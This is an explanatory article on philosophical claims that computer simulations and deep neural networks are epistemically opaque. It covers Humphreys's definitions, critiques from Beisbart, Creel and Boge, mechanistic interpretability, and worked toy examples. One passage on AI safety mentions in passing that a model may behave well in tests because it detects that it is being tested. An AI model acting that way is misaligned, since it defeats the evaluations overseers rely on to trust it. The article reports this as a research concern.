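# Epistemic opacity arguments about deep neural networks

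## Simulations, trained networks and what it means to know how they work

In the philosophy of science, a process is epistemically opaque to a person who does not know everything about it that matters for the purpose at hand, such as justifying its result. The philosopher Paul Humphreys applied this idea to computer simulations in 2004. He later argued that some computations are opaque in a stronger sense, because humans, by their nature, cannot acquire the missing knowledge. From about 2019, other philosophers began to make similar claims about deep neural networks, the systems behind today's language models and image classifiers. Meanwhile, researchers in a new field have studied the internal workings of trained networks and had some success in explaining them. It is not obvious how far that success counts against the philosophers' claims, partly because "knowing how a network works" can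 mean several things.

### Computer simulations

A simulation starts from a model of some target, such as a storm, a galaxy or a housing market. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) defines a simulation, in the narrow sense, as a program that works out step by step, and approximately, how a mathematical model behaves. Meteorologists and nuclear physicists were the first scientists to use such programs, just after the Second World War. Their models were typically equations for quantities that change continuously. A digital computer works in separate steps, so the modeller divides time (and often space) into small pieces and replaces the equation with a rule for getting from one piece to the next. Programmers call this making the model discrete.

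A cooling cup of coffee illustrates how a simulation works. Suppose the coffee is at 80 degrees in a room at 20 degrees, and cools at a rate, in degrees per minute, of one tenth of the difference between the two temperatures. With steps of one minute, the rule is: new temperature = old temperature − 0.1 × (old temperature − 20). Running it gives 74 degrees after one minute, 68.6 after two and 63.74 after three. The exact solution of the underlying equation is about 64.4 degrees at three minutes, so the simulation is off by roughly 0.7 degrees, and shorter steps would reduce the error. A simulation of a severe storm has the same structure on a much larger scale. It divides the atmosphere into a grid and updates the variables in every cell at each time step.

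Some simulations are not based on equations of this sort. In Thomas Schelling's segregation model of 1971, the agents are squares of two colours on a chess board, and each has a preference about how many of its neighbours share its colour. Schelling found that even mild preferences produced a fully segregated board after several rounds, although none of the rules called for segregation. So a person can write every rule of a simulation and still have to run it to learn what it does.

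The modeller does have a reason for each rule. The cooling rule comes from a law of physics, and Schelling's comes from a hypothesis about neighbours. Engineers can therefore check whether the code carries out the algorithm they intended (the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this check as "code verification"). The check makes sense only because someone had a particular algorithm in mind.

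### Trained networks

A neural network consists of many small computing units. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024) describes a unit as taking in some numbers, multiplying each by a weight, summing the products and adding a constant, the bias. The unit then applies a fixed nonlinear function to the total, often max(0, z), which leaves a positive total z unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. The result is the unit's activation. Units sit in layers, and in the simplest design the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. The layers between the input and the output are the hidden layers, and a "deep" network has many layers.

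The designers choose the number of layers, the number of units in each layer, the nonlinear function the units apply, the training data and settings such as the size of each learning step, but not the weights and biases. Those start as small random numbers, and gradient descent adjusts them. The training program runs the network on examples with known right answers and computes a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. It then calculates how a slight increase in each weight would change the loss, and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. Backpropagation makes this practical by calculating all these rates of change in one pass backwards through the layers. The program repeats the cycle over a great many examples. For a language model, the right answer is the next word of the text, so nobody has to label the examples.

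The main difference between simulations and trained networks is that people write a simulation's rules, while training sets a network's weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of networks, describes this as the difference between specifying how a model learns and specifying what it learns. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) says that developers need only design the training process, and that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

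The boundary between simulations and trained networks is not sharp. Climate modellers tune parameters to represent clouds too small for their grid, and some now use neural networks inside a simulation to do the same job. But the tuned parameters in a conventional climate model belong to rules that someone wrote down for a reason. Scientists also tend to use simulations where they have an established theory of the target system, and machine learning where they do not know the causal relationships, so a theory that might explain the output is more often available for a simulation.

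### A network small enough to work by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each of them 0 or 1. It has one hidden layer of two units and a single output:

h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − 2·h2

There are only four possible inputs, so the whole behaviour of the network on them fits in a small table.

| x1 | x2 | x1 + x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
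| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and otherwise it is 0. Logicians call this function "exclusive or". Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that a single unit of the older, threshold type cannot compute it. Such a unit divides the plane of inputs with a straight line and gives 1 on one side and 0 on the other, but no straight line separates (0, 1) and (1, 0) from (0, 0) and (1, 1). The hidden layer solves this by sending both (0, 1) and (1, 0) to the same activations, h1 = 1 and h2 = 0, which a straight line can separate from the activations for the other two inputs.

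Jurafsky and Martin use these same weights and point out that they stipulated them, whereas a real network's weights come from training. A simple example shows how training could supply one of them. Suppose every weight is correct except the weight on h2, called w, which is −1.5 instead of −2. For the input (1, 1) the output is then 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, when it should be 0. If the loss is the square of the error, it is 0.25 here. In general, the loss for this input is (2 + w)², and its slope is 2(2 + w), which is 1 at w = −1.5. A positive slope means that lowering w will lower the loss. If the program subtracts a tenth of the slope from w, w becomes −1.6 and the loss falls to 0.16. Repeating the step brings w as close to −2 as needed. The other three inputs have no effect on w, because h2 is zero for all of them. In real training all the weights change at once, from random starting values, but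 the principle is the same. The program adjusts the weights using the right answers and the slopes, without ever using the idea of exclusive or.

The arithmetic (the weights, the sums and the replacement of negative numbers with zero) and the phrase "exclusive or" both correctly describe the same process in this network, but a person can know one description without knowing the other. Somebody could check every sum in the table and fail to notice the pattern in the last column. The phrase also doesn't determine the weights, since doubling the weights into h1 and halving the weight out of it gives a different network with the same outputs. And the arithmetic covers inputs to which the phrase does not apply, such as (0.5, 0.5), where the network outputs 1 even though exclusive or is not defined for halves.

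In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) borrow the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between three levels of a computation, which are its goal, the algorithm that reaches it, and the physical implementation. In the small network, the goal is to compute exclusive or. The algorithm is something like "count the ones, and take away two if there are two of them". The implementation is the particular weights and the hardware that multiplies them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that people already know essentially everything about a neural network's implementation, since they can read off every weight and rerun any computation exactly, but that their ignorance begins at the level of the algorithm.

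Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, makes much the same observation about large networks. They are fully transparent in a mathematical sense, because every weight can be inspected, even if there are billions. But scientists generally lack an interpretation of those weights that shows how the parts work together to produce the output. Such an interpretation is obvious in a network with two hidden units, whereas nobody can get one just by inspecting a billion weights.

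### Mechanistic interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability is the research field that tries to supply such readings. It explains a trained network's behaviour by finding the internal parts and interactions that produce it. Barez and colleagues also require researchers to test their explanations by intervening on those parts, because a correlation between a part and a behaviour is weak evidence that the part produces the behaviour. A feature is a pattern of activity inside the network that researchers treat as representing something, such as an edge in an image or one sense of a word. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable piece of the network's computation. Sharkey and colleagues divide the work into breaking the network into components, forming hypotheses about what each component does, and testing those hypotheses.

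All of this takes a minute on the exclusive-or network, whose components are h1 and h2. The hypothesis is that h1 counts the ones in the input and that h2 is a feature for "both inputs are 1", which the output unit uses to cancel the count of two. If that is right, forcing h2 to zero should leave a network that only counts ones. The outputs do become 0, 1, 1 and 2, the sums of the two inputs. The circuit here is the entire network, but in a large model a circuit is a small part of the network and is much harder to find, partly because a single unit often responds to several seemingly unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features in patterns spread across many units.

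People in the field often compare their work to reverse-engineering a compiled program, which *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) credits to the researcher Chris Olah. The comparison is good up to a point, but compiled code usually started as source code that a programmer wrote and could read, and a trained network did not. It is therefore an assumption that the network contains something readable to recover, and the more careful authors treat it as one. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists it among the informal working assumptions of the field, which does not yet have an agreed formal definition of a mechanistic description. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call it the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that when networks generalise beyond their training data, the algorithms they have learned are ones that humans can understand. They argue that the whole project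 would be intractable without it.

### Unknown or unknowable

The conjecture contradicts the claim that networks are opaque because of their nature and ours. Saying what would count as evidence between them takes some care, because "nobody knows how this network works" is a different claim from "nobody could know how this network works." The first is about the present, and a single good explanation can overturn it for the network in question. The second is about what is possible. It is false of the exclusive-or network, so anyone who makes it about large trained networks needs a reason that does not also apply to tiny ones.

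Much then depends on the reason. If it is that a large network performs more steps than any person could follow, a short and accurate account of what the steps achieve might supply the missing knowledge. Or it might be beside the point, because people still could not follow the steps. Barez and colleagues describe the field's present limits, such as incomplete explanations and methods that scale badly, as open challenges and "not fundamental barriers". They support this by pointing to research under way on each problem. That is a sensible attitude for researchers, but it will not persuade a philosopher who thinks the barrier lies in the human mind and not in the methods. This leaves open whether the results of mechanistic interpretability count against the claim that networks cannot be known, or only against the claim that they are not yet known.

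Whether a network's internals are only unknown or are unknowable affects how scientists can justify the conclusions they draw from it. Doboszewski and Elder (2026) note in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* that philosophers often tie both trust in a model and understanding of its target to transparency, though both links are in dispute. For AI safety, the question affects what researchers can hope to learn by examining a model's internals. Testing cannot provide enough assurance, because two models with identical outputs may work quite differently, and a model can behave well in a test because it has detected signs of being tested. If the internals are only unknown, more research could provide that assurance, but if they are unknowable, it will have to come from somewhere else.

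## What Humphreys meant by essential epistemic opacity

The claim that some computations are unknowable to people, not merely unknown, comes from a dispute over whether computer simulation raised any new questions for the philosophy of science. The exact wording of the two definitions matters because later writers applied them to neural networks.

### The dispute with Frigg and Reiss

Humphreys (2004), in *Extending Ourselves*, gave the first systematic philosophical account of computational methods in science. He compared them to scientific instruments, since a computer extends the mathematics people can use much as a telescope extends what they can observe. But in many simulations, he wrote, the relation between the initial and final states is opaque because "most steps in the process are not open to direct inspection and verification". Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, traces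 philosophers' preoccupation with opacity to this work.

Frigg and Reiss (2009), in *The philosophy of simulation*, argued that the claims of novelty were overblown. They wrote that simulations raise "few if any new philosophical problems", and that the problems peculiar to them are mostly mathematical or psychological. One example is a double pendulum, whose bob hangs from an arm with a hinge in it. When the hinge is locked, it is an ordinary pendulum whose equation can be solved exactly on paper, but once the hinge is free, somebody has to compute the motion numerically. Frigg and Reiss pointed out that the symbols in the equation still stand for the same angles and positions. If a mathematician found new functions that solved the harder equation exactly, mathematics would advance, but nobody would have to rethink how the model relates to the world.

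Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, replied that the position of human beings had changed. With few exceptions, philosophers had treated knowledge as something that people have, but a growing number of sciences now had better authorities than people. This raised the question of how people can understand and evaluate scientific methods that go beyond their own abilities, which he called the anthropocentric predicament. He set aside fully automated science and discussed only the "hybrid" case, in which people and machines share the work and human limits therefore still matter. Essential epistemic opacity is the first of four new issues he lists. The last, the need to attend to what is possible in practice, affects how one should read the first.

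### The two definitions

A process is epistemically opaque, in the weaker sense, to an agent X at a time t if and only if X does not know at t all of its epistemically relevant elements. In the stronger sense, it is essentially epistemically opaque to X exactly when knowing them all is impossible for X, "given the nature of X". Humphreys used a single notion of opacity in his 2004 book, but later wrote in a footnote that he had come to think the distinction useful.

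Logical symbols make the structure easier to see. Let e stand for any epistemically relevant element of the process, and let K(X, e, t) mean that X knows e at time t. The sign ∀ means "for every", ∃ means "there is at least one", ¬ means "not", and ◇ here means "the nature of X allows that".

Opaque to X at t: ¬∀e K(X, e, t)

Essentially opaque to X: ¬◇∃t ∀e K(X, e, t)

The first line means that there is at least one element X does not know at t. The second means that X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all the elements at any time. The "∃t" is an interpretation, since the stronger definition does not mention time.

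Both definitions apply to processes. According to Humphreys, code becomes a simulation only when a machine runs it. San Pedro (2020), in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, infers that algorithms, equations and theorems are not opaque in themselves. Anyone who calls a neural network opaque therefore has to say whether they mean its training or its calculation of a single output, because a person might know one process and not the other.

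Both are also relative to an agent, who need not be human. When Humphreys applies them to people, he means groups as well as individuals. No one scientist in a large collaboration understands everything, but he thinks the opacity of computations has very different sources.

Only the weaker definition is relative to a time. As San Pedro explains, it depends on the agent's state of knowledge, which can improve until nothing relevant is missing. The exclusive-or network, for example, becomes transparent to a reader who spends a minute on it. The stronger definition depends on the agent's capacities, which San Pedro assumes are fixed.

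Humphreys says little about what makes something an "epistemically relevant element", except that it depends on the kind of process. For example, he notes that one reader of a mathematical proof may need a step that another finds too trivial to mention, and that philosophers have long disagreed over whether the user of a scientific instrument has to know what happens between its input and its output. Later, Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, took the elements to be the steps of a justification, which the agent must be able to reach and check. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, took them to be whatever the agent can cite to explain the output or some other part of the process. These two definitions could pick out very different elements in a neural network.

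The remaining phrase to interpret is "given the nature of X". Human nature presumably includes a person's lifespan and memory, but it is less clear whether it includes the ability to use a notebook or a computer. The answer affects which processes count as essentially opaque.

### All of the elements, or one in particular

The stronger definition can be true of a process for two quite different reasons:

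X cannot know all the elements together: ¬◇∃t ∀e K(X, e, t)

There is an element that X cannot know at all: ∃e ¬◇∃t K(X, e, t)

The second statement implies the first, but not the other way round. Suppose a computer performs a billion additions in one second. A person who checked one addition per second without stopping would need almost 32 years to check them all, and about 1,900 years to check a minute of the computer's work. Yet this person could check any single addition that a colleague picked out.

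In the other kind of case, the knower lacks a necessary concept, so the number of elements is irrelevant. For example, a creature that could add but could not grasp subtraction could never know what the last step of the exclusive-or network does, however much time it had, even though that network has only a handful of steps.

The length of a computation supports only the first statement. To support the second, one would have to argue that something in the process takes a form that humans cannot interpret. A short account of what the steps achieve might make up for their number, but it would not help with a step that people cannot understand. In 2009, Humphreys mainly cites the speed and complexity of computations, which bear most directly on the first statement.

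### Impossible, or impossible in practice

The stronger definition concerns impossibility, but the evidence Humphreys offers for it concerns what people can do in practice. He says that most of these computations are so fast and so complex that no person or group "can in practice reproduce or understand the processes". Later in the paper he urges philosophers to pay more attention to what scientists can do in practice. A weather model, for example, is useless for prediction if it takes longer to run than the weather takes to arrive. He calls it a "philosophical fantasy" to imagine, as Frigg and Reiss did, a computer that calculates every state instantly, and he says the same of the philosopher Manfred Stöckler's remark that people could in principle work out any simulation without computers.

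This is consistent because Humphreys thinks philosophers have to decide which idealisations of a knower are legitimate, much as economists have moved from perfectly rational agents to more realistic ones. If a knower with unlimited time is a bad idealisation of a scientist, then "impossible, given the nature of X" can mean impossible for beings with short lives and limited memories. But faster machines and useful theorems change what scientists can do in practice without changing human nature.

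Humphreys's answer to the story about the new class of functions makes the problem harder. He grants that if exact solutions became available, the opacity of the relation between the model and its application "would disappear". The equation for the cooling coffee, for example, has the exact solution T = 20 + 60e^(−0.1t), which gives the temperature after an hour, about 20.1 degrees, in one line. The simulation needs sixty steps to reach nearly the same figure. Finding a formula doesn't change human nature. So if the formula removes the opacity, human nature alone cannot have made the relation opaque.

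One could defend the stronger claim by saying that the formula makes the sixty steps unnecessary but no easier to follow. The old process is still opaque, though people no longer depend on it. Humphreys's wording fits this defence, since he speaks here of the opacity of a relation and not of a process. But the defence also makes essential opacity less worrying, because people could then know everything they wanted about a result while the process that first produced it stayed opaque.

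One sentence in the paper might have shown which kind of impossibility Humphreys meant, but it is garbled in print. It reads "just as humans cannot in principle see atoms, neither can humans in principle", and stops there. Durán and Formanek suspect that one "in principle" should have been "in practice", but are not sure which.

### Four readings of "impossible"

The text can be read in several ways. Humphreys does not himself distinguish the four readings below, though he says things that fit three of them.

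| To know every relevant element is... | Support in Humphreys's 2009 paper | What would show the claim to be false |
|---|---|---|
| impossible for any reasoner | none; he has no patience with imaginary computers of unlimited speed | a possible reasoner of any kind that knows them all |
| impossible for humans with any help | parts of the process are "completely inaccessible to humans" | a possible tool or theory with which people could know them all |
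| impossible for humans without help | almost all current simulations go far beyond "the unaided human intellect" | a person who could know them all with no tools |
| not feasible at present | nobody can "in practice" reproduce or understand the process | people who know them all with the tools they now have |

The first three rows are claims about what is possible in principle. The first implies the second, and the second implies the third. The third does not imply the fourth, because something may be forever beyond people without tools and yet be feasible today for people who have them. Beisbart recounts a dispute about mathematical proof that concerned this difference. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had proved the four-colour theorem by using a computer to check more than a thousand configurations. Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that mathematicians could not survey the proof, because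 they could not check it by hand. Paul Teller replied that Appel and Haken had surveyed every configuration with the help of a computer.

Durán and Formanek considered several senses of "impossible". The logical sense would make nothing opaque, because the idea of someone knowing every step is not contradictory. A metaphysical sense would require an account of human essence, which philosophers have contested since Aristotle, and a physical sense would depend on the choice of physical theory. They settled on a common-sense reading, in which the limits are finite time, space and mental capacities. They treated essential opacity as a matter of practice rather than principle, although those limits are permanent. Their reading is closest to the third row of the table.

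Zednik also calls the impossibility practical, and cites them in support, but counts money and computing power among the limited resources. Better techniques for analysing networks could therefore "reduce the scope of the impossible", which makes sense on the fourth reading but would be odd on the first. Julian Newman's criticism also supports the fourth reading. Durán and Formanek report that Newman blames opacity on poor software engineering and holds that well-designed programs, built from separate modules, are not opaque. They answer that good engineering also creates some opacity, because programmers deliberately hide the details of one level from people working at another.

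Writers still use the terms in different ways. Record, in *Technology and Epistemic Possibility*, distinguishes what particular people can know using the technology they have from what a being like Laplace's demon, an imaginary intellect without human limits, could know "in principle". These are the two ends of the table, and the argument about neural networks is mostly about the cases between them. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) uses "in principle" for systems that no human, whether user or developer, is in a position to understand, and classes virtually all systems trained on large datasets as opaque both in principle and in practice. That definition does not specify what tools the user or developer may have. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, explicitly sets aside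 whether such opacity results from physical reality or only from a judgement that checking the steps is not worthwhile. That is reasonable for many purposes, but the difference is crucial to whether a network is unknowable.

### Degrees of opacity

The 2009 definitions treat a process as either opaque to an agent or not. San Pedro argues that opacity comes in degrees. One person may know more about a process than another does, or more than they did a year earlier, and some processes are harder to know than others. Essential opacity is then the level below which a given agent cannot reduce the opacity of a given process.

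San Pedro leaves open how to measure degrees of opacity. One crude measure is the number of relevant elements that the agent does not know. On that measure, a process is essentially opaque if the lowest number the agent could reach is above zero, even if it is only one element in a billion. A network could therefore be essentially opaque to people who knew nearly everything relevant about it. Drawing a more pessimistic conclusion from essential opacity requires showing that this minimum is large.

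San Pedro's main example is a simple pendulum, whose angle θ obeys the equation

d²θ/dt² + (g/L) sin θ = 0

where L is the pendulum's length and g the acceleration due to gravity. He treats this as a problem for a computer, and hence, on Humphreys's view, as an essentially opaque process. But for small swings sin θ is almost equal to θ. The two differ by less than 0.2 per cent at 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees), and by about 16 per cent at 1 radian (57 degrees). Putting θ in place of sin θ gives an equation with a textbook solution, θ(t) = θ₀ cos(√(g/L) t), which a student can follow from beginning to end. The physicist's knowledge of when the approximation is safe has turned an opaque process into a transparent one. San Pedro concludes that computer simulations are not necessarily opaque.

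He considers the objection that the simplified problem is no longer a computer simulation, and answers that this depends on whether the term covers the whole practice of choosing and simplifying a model or only the number-crunching. He takes more seriously the thought that expert knowledge may itself be opaque, in which case the physicist has moved the opacity somewhere else and not removed it. There is also a simpler limitation. The student's formula is only good for small swings, so it does not make the original process, which covered swings of any size, transparent. (Large swings do have an exact solution as well, in terms of the elliptic functions that mathematicians developed in the nineteenth century. The pendulum is thus a real instance of the discovery that Frigg and Reiss imagined.)

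### Opacity as resistance to understanding

Beisbart finds the original definition unclear and too narrow. It is unclear what an agent has to know about an element: that it exists, what it contributes, or whether its result is correct. It is also unclear how finely to divide the process. If the elements are large, such as the state of the whole model at a given time, a scientist can know them, and the simulation is not opaque. If they are as small as single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that each one is relevant.

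The argument that Humphreys's 2009 definition is too narrow rests on a thought experiment. Super-scientist Susan knows every relevant computation in a simulation and has checked them all, so by that definition nothing is opaque to her. She may know that a variable exceeded 1 at some step, and know the values of all the variables one step earlier, without grasping that the earlier values are the reason. She also may not be able to tell what would have happened if one computation had gone wrong. She lacks understanding, and knowing more about the steps would not provide it.

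Beisbart starts from the everyday sense of "opaque" as hard to see through, and treats opacity as a disposition to resist knowledge and understanding. An application of a method is opaque to the extent that average scientists who have set it up and run it for the first time would find it difficult to know and understand why the outcome arose. A method is opaque to the extent that its typical applications are. Beisbart rejects defining opacity in terms of impossibility because nobody could then ever overcome it.

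The British Met Office's climate model HadCM3 is an example. One simulation with it gave a rise in average sea level of 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. An explanation of that figure could refer to the computer's circuits, its computations or the climate in the model. The first two kinds of explanation are too detailed for anyone to know. Scientists can give the third, because it requires only the starting conditions, the model's dynamics and good evidence that the program solves the equations accurately enough. Understanding the result is much harder. A scientist who understood it could say how it would have differed if the modellers had treated clouds differently, or what change would have produced 0.32 metres instead.

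One could object that scientists can find such things out by changing the model and running it again. Beisbart replies that this takes a lot of computing time, and that the definition requires only that finding out be difficult. He also considers replying that a simulation should not count as one of the scientist's own tools when the question is whether it is opaque to the scientist. He leaves this undecided, because the proper knower may now be a person and a machine together.

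This account suits working scientists better than the 2009 definitions do, since they can make an opaque method less opaque by degrees. But it cannot replace the stronger definition for anyone who wants to know whether a network is unknowable, because people sometimes succeed at very difficult things. It does change which kind of success matters. Susan knows every step and still does not understand the outcome, whereas Beisbart accepts that a simulation would not be opaque to someone who could reliably work out the effects of changes to its hardware or model, no matter how many computations that person had never checked. Predicting the exclusive-or network's outputs with h2 forced to zero was a small example of such an inference. Beisbart expects the account to apply to machine learning too, but leaves the question of whether trained systems are more opaque than simulations to later work.

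## How the claim was extended from simulations to deep learning

The simplest way to extend Humphreys's idea to deep learning is to apply his weaker definition unchanged, as Stefan Buijsman and Juan Durán do in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*. They conclude that machine learning models have a high degree of epistemic opacity because a training program sets the weights automatically, there are too many weights for anyone to monitor, and nobody can easily tell from the finished model which patterns it relies on. This is hard to dispute, since the weaker definition requires only that people do not currently know something. Other writers make stronger claims, and they disagree about which part of a network is opaque and whether anyone could ever come to know it.

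### A mismatch with human reasoning

In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished several reasons why people may not know how an algorithm works. A company may keep it secret, or people may be unable to read code. But even an expert with full access faces a further difficulty, which Burrell described as a mismatch. Machine learning optimises a mathematical function in a space with very many dimensions, while people reason on a small scale and look for steps that mean something to them. (Each weight or bias adds a dimension to the space that training searches. The exclusive-or network has six weights and three biases, two of which happen to be zero, so its space has nine dimensions. A large language model's has billions.)

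Schliesser notes in *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* that Burrell never defines opacity, and that the mismatch she describes is a variant of what Humphreys had in mind. The mismatch combines two difficulties that Humphreys's stronger definition also covers. There may be too many elements for a person to know together, and a single element may make no sense to them.

Burrell did not say that either difficulty was insurmountable. She granted that a programmer can implement a learning algorithm so simply that its logic is almost fully comprehensible, but said that such a version is unlikely to be useful and that useful models have some unavoidable complexity. The exclusive-or network, which is easy to understand but has no practical use, fits this description. Her claim is therefore about what useful networks tend to be like, and it leaves open whether people could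 come to understand one with enough work.

### Which algorithm, how the code realises it, and what happened in a run

Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, also set aside secrecy and lack of expertise to focus on opacity that troubles skilled people. One of her examples is the Large Hadron Collider, where physicists must discard all but about 100 of the 600 million collisions detected each second. Some called the prospect of using deep learning for this "a nightmare" because nobody could reconstruct why a network had kept some collisions and discarded others.

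Creel divides knowledge of a computation into three kinds. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm the system carries out. Structural transparency is knowing how the code realises that algorithm, which takes more than being able to read the code. Run transparency is knowing what happened on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the data. All three are easy to achieve for the exclusive-or network. Its algorithm counts the ones and subtracts two if there are two, the weights show how it does so, and for the input (1, 1) the hidden units have the values 2 and 1. In larger systems, people often have one kind of knowledge without the others.

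Cosmologists working on the Dark Energy Survey, for instance, knew exactly which algorithm they wanted to use but did not fully know how their code implemented it. When they ran the calculation with two standard software packages and compared the results, they found coding errors that nobody in the field had noticed.

Creel takes the example of climate models from Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg. Modellers build them from submodels of the oceans, the ice, the clouds and so on, adding pieces over many years. When the pieces do not fit, a programmer patches the code until it works, with no theoretical reason for the patch. The model may appear to have a tidy high-level algorithm, but the patches can change what the program does, so even competent programmers do not know which algorithm they have written. A small neural network is perhaps a clearer example, since a person could trace an image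 through every layer and predict its classification without seeing why the network gets it right.

Knowing the algorithm and the code is also not enough to explain every run. Telescopes that hang from high-altitude balloons are exposed to cosmic rays, which can flip a bit in the electronics from 0 to 1 or back and corrupt the data. Engineers use circuits that detect and repair these flips. If a ray flipped the bit that stores the sign of the last weight in the exclusive-or network, −2 would become 2, and the output for (1, 1) would be 2 + 2 = 4. Even someone who had mastered the network's design could not find the cause of that output by studying the design.

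Creel's remaining examples are methods for making networks less opaque. LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016, explains a classifier's decisions one at a time. The program varies the input slightly, records how the output changes, and fits a simple linear formula to the results. If a diagnostic system predicts flu, for example, LIME gives the doctor a short list of factors behind the prediction, such as sneezing, a headache and no fatigue. Creel counts this as functional transparency for that one decision, but not as structural or run transparency.

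The exclusive-or network shows how much such a formula can leave out. For inputs close to (1, 1), its output is 2 − x1 − x2, so in a local explanation each input lowers the output. For small positive inputs close to (0, 0), the output is x1 + x2, so each input raises it. Both explanations are exactly right where they apply, but neither shows that the network computes exclusive or. Creel accepts that the diagnostic system never draws up a list of symptoms, and calls LIME's product an "ersatz explanation". But then it seems generous to count that product as knowledge of which algorithm the system carries out, since the doctor has learned a different algorithm that agrees with the original in one small region.

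The other method is visualisation. Researchers at Google started from an image of random noise and changed it repeatedly, each time keeping the change that made a trained network more likely to label the image "dumbbell". The resulting pictures showed dumbbells, but also arms lifting them. The researchers suspected that every dumbbell in the training pictures had an arm attached. Creel classes this as run transparency, because it revealed something about the training data that nobody could have guessed from the network's correct answers. The run here is the network's training, not its classification of a particular picture. The researchers still couldn't easily tell which units to alter, so the usual remedy in such cases is to retrain the network with better pictures.

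Creel uses these cases to argue against Humphreys, who wrote in 2004 that where opacity cannot be removed, scientists must give up insisting on transparency and improve their models by trial and error. Creel thinks this is premature, because scientists want transparency for good reasons. Many scientific explanations work by identifying the parts of a mechanism, and often the only way to check a computed result is to examine how the computer produced it. If full transparency is impossible, people can still aim for the kind their task requires.

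Creel also disputes the importance of speed. Humphreys had mentioned that computations are too fast to follow and suggested that a process would become transparent if someone slowed it down enough to examine each step. Schliesser defines "Humphreys opacity" as the inability to survey the steps in a timely manner. Creel replies that even the simplest calculation on a modern computer is too fast to follow, yet a programmer can read the log afterwards. People can't check a long computation because it has too many steps. Even someone who checked every step might, like Beisbart's super-scientist Susan, still not understand the result.

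Creel still believes that complex computation will always keep some "ineliminable" opacity, because the factors that influence a network's classifications differ in kind, as well as in number, from what people accept as reasons. This may well be true of some factors, but the dumbbell example is weak evidence for it. The network's reliance on arms was odd, but arms are familiar, and nobody had trouble understanding the fact once the pictures revealed it. Creel is more cautious about networks in general, saying only that in "all but the smallest" it would be difficult to predict the outcome without tracing each step. Her examples mostly support this much weaker claim.

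### How a network learns, and what it has learned

Creel's categories apply to any computer program. In 2021, the philosopher Florian Boge argued that deep learning is also opaque in a way that simulations are not. He distinguished how-opacity, which is not knowing how a network changes its function in response to data, from what-opacity, which is not knowing what it has learned from the data. How-opacity comes from the complexity of the algorithm, so Boge regards it as continuous with the opacity of simulations. How-opacity may not matter much for understanding the world, since, as Emily Sullivan had pointed out, people can learn from Schelling's segregation model without knowing what language the programmer used. Boge argues that what-opacity has no counterpart in simulations, because people wrote the algorithm that determines how a simulation's starting values lead to its results, whereas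 a network picks out complicated features of the data that nobody specified.

His main evidence is a 2014 particle physics study by Baldi and colleagues. Physicists describe collisions using low-level features, which come fairly directly from the detector, and high-level features, which are formulas they have devised to combine the low-level ones. The part of a particle's momentum that points away from the beam is a low-level feature, and the mass of a particle that decayed before it reached the detector is a high-level one. Baldi and colleagues trained deep networks, shallow networks and boosted decision trees to pick out interesting collisions in simulated data. The shallow networks and decision trees did much better when they had the high-level features. The deep networks beat them with the low-level features alone, and improved only modestly when the high-level ones were added. Baldi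 and colleagues concluded that the deep networks were learning the insight in the physicists' formulas without being given the formulas.

Exclusive or is a small example of the same thing. No weighted sum of x1 and x2 computes it, but with the product x1·x2 as an extra input, the weighted sum x1 + x2 − 2·x1·x2 does, giving 0, 1, 1 and 0 for the four inputs. The product serves as a high-level feature. The network with a hidden layer works without this extra input because its unit h2 already equals x1·x2 for all four inputs.

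Boge also cites a network that predicts the distances between amino acids in a folded protein, which Senior and colleagues described in 2020. They calculated which inputs most affected its predictions and found that it was using information about the protein's substructures, which are not plainly visible in the amino acid sequence. In both cases, Boge counts the feature that drives the network's success as epistemically relevant because it is also what a scientist would most like to know about.

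He counts the two kinds of opacity as independent if researchers can address each with its own set of variables, referring to different features of the process. To show that they can, he gives a study for each kind. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) measured how much information each hidden layer carried about the input and the desired output during training. They found two phases, one in which the layers gained information about the output and another in which they shed superfluous information about the input. (Saxe and colleagues later found that this pattern depends heavily on the nonlinear function the units apply.) The inputs were points on a sphere, standing in for a wide range of possible tasks, so the study could help explain how networks learn but not what any of them had learned.

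For what-opacity, Boge draws on data planing, a method Chang and colleagues introduced in 2018. It removes the information about one physical quantity from the data to see how much worse the network does. Suppose 80 of 100 interesting collisions and 30 of 100 background collisions have a mass in a certain range. A network could tell the two groups apart fairly well by mass alone. Planing gives each interesting collision a weight of 1/80 inside the range and 1/20 outside it, and each background collision a weight of 1/30 inside and 1/70 outside. Both groups then have a total weight of 1 inside the range and 1 outside it, so the mass no longer helps to distinguish them.

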